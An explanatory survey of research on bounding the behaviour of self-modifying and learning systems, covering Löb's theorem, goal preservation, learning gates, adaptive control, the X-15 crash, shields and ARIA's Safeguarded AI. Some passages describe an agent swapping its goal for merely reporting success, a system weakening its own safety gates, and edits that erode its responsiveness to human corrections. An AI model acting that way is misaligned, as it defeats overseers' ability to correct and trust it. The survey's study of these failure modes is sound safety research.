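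The simplest remedy is to give B weaker axioms, which A's stronger ones can prove reliable. B must then give its own successor still weaker axioms, and so on, until a finite supply of stronger axioms runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it can rely only on probabilities.

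Probabilistic reasoning may make the problem easier. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. These agents, too, keep a way of making decisions, but this does not necessarily limit what they do.

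For a bound on actions, such as the $500 limit, Jilk's filter offers a simpler solution. A only has to prove that every payment B makes still passes through the unchanged filter, without having to trust B's reasoning about safety. This is a fact about B's program, and Löb's theorem does not prevent A from proving it.

### Whether an agent would keep its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied whether agents that can change their own goals would choose to do so, depending on how they value the future. Suppose the purchasing agent could replace its goal of keeping the office stocked with the goal of reporting that the office is stocked. If it scores the future by whichever goal it will have then, it gains from the swap because the new goal is so easy to satisfy. If it scores the future by its present goal and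 correctly predicts what it would do after the swap, it keeps its goal because it expects the swap to leave the shelves empty. If it uses its present goal but overlooks how the swap would affect its later behaviour, it may make the swap by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless, as measured by the agent's present goals, if the agent is perfectly rational, judges the future by those goals and takes the effects of a change into account. Maier and colleagues argue that training always leaves an agent with a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended. If they are right, the same reasoning leads the agent to preserve that error.

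Perfect rationality also matters. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak studied four kinds of flawed agent: one that sometimes chooses an action that is not the best, one with slightly wrong values, one with a wrong model of the world, and one that discounts the future at the wrong rate. The loss from the first flaw could grow exponentially once the agent was able to modify itself, but the harm from the other three did not grow over time.

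This can happen through discounting. Suppose an agent accepts any plan whose value is within $1 of the best, and counts a dollar lost at the next step as 95 cents lost now. A rewrite that will cost about $1.05 from the next step onwards counts as a $1 loss now, so the agent may accept it. The new version tolerates a loss of $1.05 and may accept a rewrite that raises this to about $1.11. After 50 such rewrites the tolerated loss is $13, and after 100 it is about $169. This is a worst case, since the agent need not choose a bad rewrite each time. But each rewrite is acceptable by the standards of the version that makes it, so a developer cannot rely on the agent's judgment to stop the tolerated loss from growing.

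### An argument that AI would not improve itself

If rewriting is so risky for an agent's goals, a capable agent might decide against it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). The usual argument is that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten humans. Salib applies the same argument to an AI that is about to build a more capable one. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

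Salib argues that an AI would often fail to protect itself by giving its successor the same objective. If a factory AI is rewarded for the paper clips it makes itself, a stronger system with a copy of that objective would compete with it for steel. Giving both systems a single shared objective does not solve the problem either, because training can leave a system pursuing something that was merely correlated with the objective. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An AI whose goals arose this way could not simply copy them into a successor, because nobody knows how to read them out of the weights.

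Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved version with the original's goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment hardest, because average people can follow the argument that advanced AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability if the AIs could decide. He adds that several AIs might hold back together, for instance by showing one another their code.

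In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to modify themselves, and agree that an AI would judge changes by its present goals. They distinguish these goals from the machinery it uses to make predictions. Accurate predictions help with almost any goal, so an AI that keeps getting biology experiments wrong has a reason to repair whatever produces the errors. An AI with the goal of baking cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change the goal, because keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI might remove traits that its developers hoped to keep. Curiosity, for example, is a rough guide to which information is worth having, and an AI that could calculate this directly might remove its curiosity. Small early differences in how an AI edits itself could then lead to very different final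 goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Salib's argument, but the disagreement depends largely on whether an AI can improve its abilities without disturbing its goals. The danger Salib describes is small if the AI can replace a slow prediction routine and leave everything else alone, but much greater if it must retrain a network that nobody can interpret. Salib counts faster hardware as a relatively low-risk way to improve. He also excludes narrow systems with no model of their own goals, which people could use to improve AI, so his argument gives little reassurance about an agent that edits code because a developer has told it to. Neither side offers a proof, and a developer who expects an AI to show restraint is only predicting how it will respond to its incentives, which is a poor basis for promising bounded behaviour.

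### When a self-modifying system can still learn

A system may keep its goals and still rewrite itself into something that learns badly. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies when one important guarantee about learning fails. The guarantee concerns a class of models, meaning all the models a learner could end up with. For any margin of error and level of confidence, one can say in advance how many examples are enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best model in the class, with that level of confidence. The number holds whatever process produces the examples, as long as the process stays the same and the examples are independent of one another.

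Whether such a number exists depends on the capacity of the class. For yes-or-no predictions, capacity is the largest number of cases on which models in the class can match every possible pattern of answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that takes a number between −1 and 1 and answers yes or no according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line. It can match any answers on two points, but it cannot match yes, no, yes on three because it changes sign at most once. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any answers on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten past cases is no evidence about the eleventh.

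The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Each increase can look justified because a higher degree never fits that data worse. The guarantee still holds if the degree has a cap suited to the amount of data. Without a cap, the learner can keep raising the degree until no amount of data is enough for the guarantee to hold. Changing only the training method is different because it alters how the learner searches a class of models, but not which models the class contains.

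Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the set of all models the system could reach by changing itself has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. Even if each version contains a single fixed rule, and so has no capacity to fit data, a system that can pick its next version from an unlimited list of such rules may be able to fit any data.

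The theorem describes the worst case. A system that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the data it receives. Large neural networks often do, even with far more capacity than bounds of this kind would justify. Every real computer has finite memory, so its capacity cannot become infinite. The practical concern for a developer is whether capacity grows faster than the supply of independent data.

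To keep a system on the safe side, Wang and colleagues propose two gates, checks that accept or reject a proposed change before it takes effect. The capacity gate accepts a change only if the new models lie within a family whose capacity is at most *K*. The validation gate compares the old and new models on *n* cases kept apart from training, and requires

*new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)*

*τ* is the minimum true improvement the developer requires, and *ε* allows for sampling error. *ε* is roughly √((*K* + log(1/*δ*))/*n*), where *δ* is the accepted probability that *ε* is too small. The developer must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation cases. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least *τ*, however many changes the system proposes.

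The test is demanding. With *K* = 50, 10,000 validation cases and *δ* = 5%, and ignoring a constant factor in the formula, *ε* is about 7.3 percentage points. A change must then cut the measured error by more than 15 points to secure a real improvement of 1 point. With a million cases, a cut of 2.5 points would be enough. The rule also limits how often the system can improve. If its error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 5%, it can make at most 15 changes that each gain a full point.

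Wang and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on the gates staying in place. A system that can edit its gates may gain utility by weakening them, so somebody has to make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or guard them with a further gate. That further gate would need guarding too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. They also assume that the data are independent samples from a fixed source, which is hard to meet for an agent in use. The purchasing agent's records do not qualify, because it sees deliveries only from the suppliers it picks. Even when every condition holds, the rule limits only the average error on a task, so the agent could still place a disastrous order.

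The ability to keep learning matters for safety because people correct AI systems by giving them new information. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call a self-modifying system "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections after any permitted series of changes. They describe a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If its own edits gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections, it can keep performing well while each correction has less effect. A system with too much capacity may instead treat a correction as an isolated exception. If it were told not to order from a fraudulent supplier, it would avoid that name but order from the same firm under another name. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have validated these failure types in deployed systems, but their argument gives developers a reason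 to test how a system responds to correction as well as how it behaves.

### How many changes a gate can let through

A gate that checks the safety of a system's proposed changes has to reject dangerous ones without stopping improvement altogether. The preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) states this as two conditions on an endless series of proposed changes. Let *δₙ* be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th change if it is unsafe, and let *TPRₙ*, the true positive rate, be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. The sum of all the *δₙ* must be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of all the *TPRₙ* must be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting improvements.

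Scrivens distinguishes gates that classify from gates that verify. A classifier scores each change on a few features and accepts those that look safe. A verifier accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe, so its *δₙ* is zero. When safe and unsafe changes overlap on the features a classifier uses, its two acceptance rates obey

*TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β*, with *β* less than 1

where *C* and *β* depend on how much the two groups overlap. As the developer pushes the risk towards zero, the acceptance of safe changes must fall to zero as well. If the risk allowed at step *n* shrinks like 1/*n²*, or like any other power of *n* that gives a finite total, then the sum of the *TPRₙ* is also finite and improvement eventually stops. Some schedules that shrink more slowly escape this result, but a limit on any fixed number of changes still applies to them.

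As an example of the fixed limit, suppose a system proposes a million changes and the developer allows a total risk of 1, spread evenly, so that *δ* is one in a million at each step. Suppose also that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, with the safe average 1.0 standard deviation higher, a distance called the separation. To let through only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier's threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. This is 3.75 above the safe average, so the classifier accepts only about 87 of every million safe changes, while a verifier that accepts half of them would accept 500,000.

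Both totals are calculated as if all million proposals were safe. If only a tenth were safe, both totals would fall to a tenth, and the verifier would keep its advantage. A total risk of 1 is also a loose limit. If every proposal were unsafe, the gate would let one through on average, with about a 63% chance of letting through at least one. A developer who allowed that much risk could not promise that no unsafe change would get in, only describe the precautions taken.

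The result depends heavily on the separation. Scrivens reports values between 0.059 and 0.091 for three physical systems, and at that level the same formula gives fewer than two accepted changes in a million. At a separation of 4.75, a classifier would accept half of the safe changes, as the verifier in the example does. The theorem is therefore much less restrictive for a developer who finds features that clearly distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. The theorem also assumes that changes are continuous adjustments to numerical parameters, such as a network's weights, so it may not apply to edits to code or saved notes. Its basic form assumes that the mix of proposed changes stays the same over time, but a system may well propose different changes as it improves.

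The paper's verifier starts from a version that the developer has already shown to be safe with some margin *m*, such as a robot controller whose path never comes within *m* of an obstacle in a given set of scenarios. It also needs an upper limit *L* on how far the path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. A change smaller than *m/L* cannot use up the margin, so the verifier accepts every version within that distance of the original, a region called a ball.

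This check is also a rule that accepts or rejects each change, so the limit cannot apply to every such rule. It does not apply here because the ball contains no unsafe versions, so the overlap the theorem assumes is absent. The result is better read as a limit on gates that judge changes by features on which safe and unsafe changes look alike. The verifier does well because it has better information, namely *m* and *L*, which someone has to supply.

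The number of accepted changes also makes the verifier look better than it is, because that number doesn't measure how much each change improves the system. The verifier can accept half a million changes that all stay close to the original and together achieve very little. To move further away, the developer must show that a new starting point is safe and measure its margin again. The gates that Wang and colleagues propose use the opposite standard, which a system could fail even if it satisfied the verifier's, or the reverse. They require a minimum gain from each accepted change, so the number of changes is finite.

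Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The test varied only 147,456 added parameters, which Scrivens had first trained briefly on ordinary text. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball were safe. Of the 100 sampled outside it, 92 were also safe, so the verifier accepted 50 of the 142 safe versions, or 35%.

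The sample contained only eight unsafe versions, so the test could show little about false acceptances. The guarantee depends on *L*, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five for safety. The proof fails if some untested direction is much more sensitive. For up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens has calculated limits that do not require such an estimate.

A verifier can prove that a change is safe only after someone has defined "safe" precisely. For the robot, "safe" means avoiding obstacles in listed scenarios, and for GPT-2 it meant continuing to predict text reasonably well. The verifier would therefore have accepted a version of GPT-2 that predicted text just as well but had begun to recommend fraudulent suppliers.

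## Learning systems held inside a proven bound

Control engineers can often define "safe" precisely, because they want to keep a number, such as a speed, a temperature or an angle, within limits. This is partly why they have some of the oldest proofs that a system will behave well while it is still learning. The proofs come from adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own settings as they run. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace its early growth to the autopilots of the 1950s. A fast aircraft responds to its controls differently at different heights and speeds, so an autopilot with fixed settings suits only some of those conditions.

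### A controller that learns one number

Suppose a machine should stay at position zero, and let *x* be its distance from there. Left alone, it moves away at a rate proportional to that distance. With a correction *u* from the controller, its rate of change *x'* is

*x' = ax + u*

The engineer does not know *a*. If *a* is 1 and time is in seconds, an uncorrected error grows to about 2.7 times its size every second. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with *u = −kx*, so *x' = (a − k)x*, and the error shrinks whenever *k* is greater than *a*. Since nobody knows how large *k* must be, the controller learns it by the rule

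*k' = gx²*

where *g* is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. As long as there is any error, *k* rises.

To prove that nothing runs away, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far a system is from rest and that never increases. Pick any number *k\** greater than *a*. Only the proof uses *k\**, so the controller does not need to know it. Let

*V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2g)*

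Its rate of change is

*V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k\*)x² = (a − k\*)x²*

The learned number *k* has cancelled out. Because *k\** is greater than *a*, *V'* is never positive and *V* never rises above its starting value. Both terms of *V* are squares, so *x* and *k* both stay bounded. Because *k* can only rise and is bounded, the total of *x²* over all time is finite, which forces the error *x* to settle at zero.

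With *a* = 1, *g* = 1, a starting error of 2 and *k* starting at 0, the error peaks at about 2.24 and *k* settles at about 3.24. If *a* is 10 instead, the error peaks at about 10.2. The proof shows that a limit exists for every *a*, but the limit depends on *a*, so a seller who wants to state it as a number must also assume something about *a*, such as that it is at most 10.

The controller never learns the value of *a*, since *k* stops at 3.24 when any value above 1 would have worked. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good control does not require accurate learning. To learn the true values, a controller needs inputs that vary enough to reveal them, a condition called persistent excitation. A designer can guarantee bounded behaviour without it. This is useful for promises because the bound holds throughout learning, even when the system has learned the wrong thing.

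### What a steady push does

Now add a constant disturbance *d*, such as a steady wind, so that *x' = ax + u + d*. The learned number *k* then rises for ever. If it levelled off, the total of *x²* would be finite and *x* would settle at zero, but at zero the wind still moves the machine at rate *d*, so it cannot stay there. Once *k* is well above *a*, the error is about *d/(k − a)*, and the learning rule gives

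*k ≈ a + (3gd²t)^(1/3)*

where *t* is the time elapsed. With *a*, *g* and *d* all equal to 1, *k* reaches about 15 after 1,000 seconds and about 145 after a million. Over the same period the error falls from 0.07 to 0.007, so an operator who watches only the error sees the machine performing better and better.

The equations leave out the delay that every real controller has between measuring an error and correcting it. With a delay of a tenth of a second, this machine becomes unstable after roughly a quarter of an hour, once *k* passes about 15. It overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots further. Under the learning rule, these larger errors make *k* rise faster, which makes the instability worse.

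### The X-15 crash

The first adaptive controllers had no stability proofs. The MIT rule, published in 1958, changed a controller's settings in whichever direction reduced the current error, and engineers soon found that it could become unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Another early design, the Honeywell MH-96, flew on one of the three X-15 rocket planes. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how the controller raised its gain, the counterpart of *k*, until the control signal began to oscillate at about half a cycle per second. When the oscillation passed a set threshold, the controller lowered the gain again. Pilots generally rated the plane at least as highly as the two with fixed settings, especially during re-entry.

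On 15 November 1967 this plane went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to the NASA report *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. An electrical disturbance had slightly degraded the controls during the climb. The plane had drifted off its heading and begun to descend sideways before it entered a spin. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the plane was then diving upside down. The MH-96 began to oscillate continuously, which prevented further recovery. The plane broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

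Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they worked from the radio transcript and published data on the plane. They simulated the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated plane drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that caps its learned settings and accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. With this controller, the simulated plane completed the manoeuvre under the same failure.

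Dydek and colleagues returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), again comparing the old controller with one designed around a Lyapunov function. They conclude that, with present-day controllers, all of the X-15's nearly 200 flights would have been safe. One simulated failure cannot support that conclusion. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive rocking of the wings or his recovery from the spin. The stability proof also uses equations simplified around the planned flight path, and a spinning aircraft is no longer near that path.

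Dydek and colleagues blame the crash on a sudden change in the aircraft's response that took it far outside the model behind the design, and the controller's range of adaptation was too small to compensate. This differs from the slow drift described above, because the MH-96 did lower its gain when it detected oscillation. But in both cases the machine stopped matching its designers' assumptions.

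### Proofs, counterexamples and repairs

By about 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers could keep every signal bounded and bring the error to zero for broad classes of machines. The proofs assumed that the machine had no hidden internal quantity that grows while the output looks steady. They also assumed that the designer knew how many variables the machine's equations involve, how directly the control affects the output, and whether a push in one direction moves the output up or down. In the example, if the correction acted in the wrong direction, *x'* would be *(a + k)x*, and the error and *k* would drive each other up without limit.

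Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed in simulations, from 1982 onwards, that such controllers could become unstable under small disturbances or when the machine had fast dynamics that the equations left out. The proofs were still valid, because they assumed that neither was present. But every real machine has some of each, so the proofs did not yet apply to anything an engineer could build. Annaswamy and Fradkov also describe a later proof that, for some systems and disturbances, certain commands make the learned number drift without limit.

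A related failure, called bursting, can follow a long period of good behaviour. While the inputs carry little information, the learned settings drift. If they reach a value at which each correction overshoots by as much as the error it was meant to remove, the error suddenly surges. The surge provides the missing information, so the controller relearns its settings and the machine settles again.

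Engineers repaired the learning rules in two main ways. A cap, or projection, stops *k* from rising above a chosen limit. In the example, a cap of 10 keeps *k* safely below 15, and the wind then leaves an error of about 0.11. A leak changes the rule to *k' = gx² − σk*, so that *k* slowly falls back when the error is small. With *σ* = 0.01, *k* settles at about 5.3 and the error at about 0.23.

Both repairs have a drawback. If *a* turned out to be 12, a controller with a cap of 10 could never hold the machine. With the leak, the error settles at 0.1 even on a windless day, because *k* keeps falling back towards the point where the machine starts to move away. Engineers gave up the promise that the error would vanish in exchange for a promise that it would stay small under more realistic conditions. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates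 how large a cap may be and which neglected dynamics it can tolerate, using Rohrs's counterexample as a test.

These methods do not extend easily to modern neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that proofs for adaptive controllers built on multilayer networks usually cover learning only in the last layer, and that very few cover learning in earlier layers. They also report that stability proofs are difficult and rare for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Other designs avoid this problem by relying on proofs about the equipment around the learner.

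### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a simple, verified one. A small monitor lets the complex controller run until the system approaches a limit, then hands over to the simple one. Engineers now call this kind of design runtime assurance.

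The monitor must act early enough for the simple backup controller to succeed. Suppose a car with a learned driving system travels at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 40 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 10, so the monitor must switch no later than 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. The maker can then promise that the car will stop in time whatever the learned system does. This promise assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and the road is dry. If ice cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 110 metres to stop.

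Jilk's filter for the purchasing agent needed no backup controller, because it could always refuse a payment, and refusing leaves the month's total unchanged. Refusing a command doesn't make a moving car or aircraft safe, so someone must design and verify in advance a way to bring it to safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the general argument for such designs. Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical part, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards" that engineers can fully check. Perception makes this difficult, because a guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, and usually only another learned system can provide them. Bloomfield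 and Rushby suggest layers, in which simpler guards monitor any guard that uses machine learning, and they accept that some trust in the learned parts will often remain.

A guard that enforces the purchasing agent's spending limit only has to add up purchases, and its maker can verify that it does so correctly. A guard against fraudulent suppliers would have to recognise fraud, and its maker could not verify that ability in the same way.

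### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs particular care because the system has to try actions before it knows their effects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues put a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, during training and afterwards.

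A simplified version of one of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner controls a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield treats the environment as an opponent and works out every situation from which the worst possible inflow would lead to an overflow. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the learner open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach only 99 in that time, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

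If the model behind a shield is accurate, the developer can promise a result with no allowance for error. The tank will never overflow, however badly the learner has learned, as long as the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second. Computing a shield requires a model of the environment small enough to analyse completely, which is realistic for a tank with a valve but not for the web. The developer must also leave the shield in place, because a learner that has always had one may never have learned to avoid an overflow without it.

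### Algorithms that can return no solution

Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a statistical approach, which they called Seldonian algorithms, in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user states a constraint and an acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate solution and keeps the rest for a safety test. It returns the candidate if the test shows with enough confidence that the candidate satisfies the constraint, and otherwise returns "no solution found". Thomas and colleagues tried this on predicting students' grades without favouring men or women, and on adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients.

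Suppose the makers of the invoice reader require it to misread at most 2% of amounts and accept a 5% chance that the algorithm will return a reader that breaks this limit. One common test adds a safety margin to the measured error rate:

*margin = √(log(1/δ)/(2n))*

where *δ* is the accepted chance of failure and *n* the number of test cases. With 1,000 invoices the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the algorithm returns "no solution found" even if the reader makes no mistakes at all. With 10,000 the margin is 1.2 points, and a reader with a measured error rate of 0.7% passes. Sharper tests need fewer cases, but none can avoid needing some.

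The 5% is the maximum chance that the algorithm returns a bad reader, but the share of returned readers that are bad can be much higher. If every candidate breaks the limit, every reader that passes is bad. The risk also accumulates over repeated tests. A developer who tests a new candidate each week at the 5% level could expect up to two or three bad ones to pass in a year. Keeping the risk at 5% for the whole year would mean allowing only about 0.1% each week, which requires more data or better readers. The test also assumes that future invoices will resemble the test invoices, and this assumption can fail when a new supplier uses an unusual layout.

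### A region of safe weights

For GPT-2, the size of Scrivens's ball of safe versions depended on an estimate. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a safe region of weights, a box that sets a lowest and a highest value for each weight. If every model in the box meets a stated standard on an earlier task, a developer can train on new data with any method, then move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit, and the updated model will still meet the standard.

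A box contains too many models to test one by one, so the method passes ranges through the network. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this through every layer gives an output range that covers every model in the box, and takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. The method then searches for a large box whose worst case is still acceptable.

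The standard covers all future cases of the earlier task, but the developer has only a sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add the same kind of margin as in the invoice example. With a sample of 10,000 cases, the worst-case error rate over the box must be at most 8.8% for the developer to promise a rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The margin is valid only if the developer did not use those cases to choose the box.

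They tested the method on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, two digits at a time. Ordinary training on each new pair tends to destroy what the network learned about earlier pairs. When the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, their method performed about as well as established ways of preventing this loss, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. For a set of colour photographs, they trained all of a larger network on the first task, then let only its last layer change. They also found that the largest box was not the most useful, because the search tends to widen the range of weights that hardly affect the output while holding fixed the ones that the next task needs.

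The ranges become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen. Each new task also adds its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, so the room for further learning shrinks. The guarantee covers only inputs like those of the earlier task, but developers often update a model because its inputs have changed.

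### The part the learner cannot change

| Design | What the bound limits | Main assumptions | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped adaptive control | Size of the error | Range of *a*, direction of the control's effect, size of disturbances | Learning rule and cap |
| Runtime assurance | Distance to an obstacle | Working sensors and brakes, known grip | Monitor and backup controller |
| Shielding | Water level | Greatest possible inflow | Shield |
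| Seldonian algorithm | Error rate, with stated confidence | Future cases resemble the test cases | Constraint and safety test |
| Certified weight region | Error rate on an earlier task | The earlier task's inputs stay the same | Box and the step that enforces it |

Each of these designs limits something measurable or countable, under listed conditions. That makes a promise of result possible, although for the last two designs it comes with a stated chance of failure. A seller can write "the level stays below 100 litres if the inflow stays below 2 litres a second" into a contract, and both parties can later check whether the level and the inflow stayed within those limits.

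The guarantee depends on the part of the system that stays fixed, so these designs handle learning much better than self-modification. An adaptive controller changes *k* but not the rule for changing *k*. A system that can edit its own code could delete the step that returns its weights to the box, so that step needs the same outside protection as the gates that Wang and colleagues propose.

In all these examples, people also chose the goal. A shield still works if the learner starts to pursue something unexpected, but only against the harms its designers listed. For example, a shield against overflow does not stop a learner from wasting water.

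### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to far more capable AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

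For the water tank, the world model contains the valve and the range of possible inflows, the specification is that the tank never overflows, and the verifier checks a controller against both. The ambition is to do the same for a power grid or a supply chain. The world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, but where possible it should be cautious and allow for more than will really happen.

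The main objection is that this model may be wrong. If a mains pipe bursts and 5 litres a second come through the valve, the tank can overflow even if the proof is correct. The engineer could allow for 5 litres, or for 50, but a proof can guarantee very little if the model allows for almost anything. Andrew Dickson, who shares Jilk's doubts about models of the world, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the dangers people most want to rule out involve biology and human behaviour too complex for anyone to model well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing about safety engineering in general, say that identifying the right assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job.

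The objection does not defeat the proposal when engineers already understand a system's physics, but it is much stronger for an agent that deals with people. A world model for the purchasing agent would have to cover what suppliers write on their websites and how they react to an automated buyer. No cautious limit on a supplier's behaviour is as natural as a limit on the flow through a valve.

Some researchers hope that agents can learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a predictive model as they act, while also building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It points to research in which the error of such simplifications can be measured. That would help, but an error measured in familiar situations may not hold in new ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works,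 concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or its way of evaluating plans, and can persist when the system updates itself.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed its plans. Dalrymple started it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because AI had improved faster than he expected,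 and he thought companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director with Dalrymple as an adviser, sets out the programme's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Gatekeepers also do little about openly available models, because anyone can run those models without one. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems, because events had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

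The £59 million programme ends in late 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. The tools should let AI agents search for proofs while a small trusted program checks them, since a proof is usually much harder to find than to check. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of this difference, and researchers now train neural networks to find them for systems too complicated to analyse by hand. She notes that as proving becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

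The programme's original plan would have bounded an AI system's effects on a power grid, whereas most of the current work aims to guarantee the software that AI produces. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which network traffic may pass. A firewall's scope is fixed, and a proof about its code remains valid whether a person or an AI wrote it, and whatever that AI learns next. One of the eight projects, however, concerns the containment of AI agents. In that project, a proof would cover the container and leave the agent inside free to learn.

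## What testing supports, and what is lost when the system changes

A proof needs an exact definition of "safe" and a model of the agent's surroundings, and for much of the purchasing agent's work nobody has either. For example, no one can define exactly what makes a supplier's subscription offer bad. A developer can still test the agent on thousands of shopping tasks, have people examine the results, and count how often it agreed to something it should have refused.

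### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the agent breaks a rule on a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without a violation is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. If the developer sees no violations, any value of *p* that would make such a record very unlikely can be ruled out. Taking "very unlikely" to mean less than 5%, the upper limit on *p* is about

*3/n*

because *e⁻³* is about 5%. So 3,000 clean tasks support the claim "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence".

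If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% permits 100 violations a day. To support a limit of one in a million, or one violation every ten days, the developer needs about three million test tasks without a violation. A single violation in *n* test tasks raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4.7 million tasks to support the same claim.

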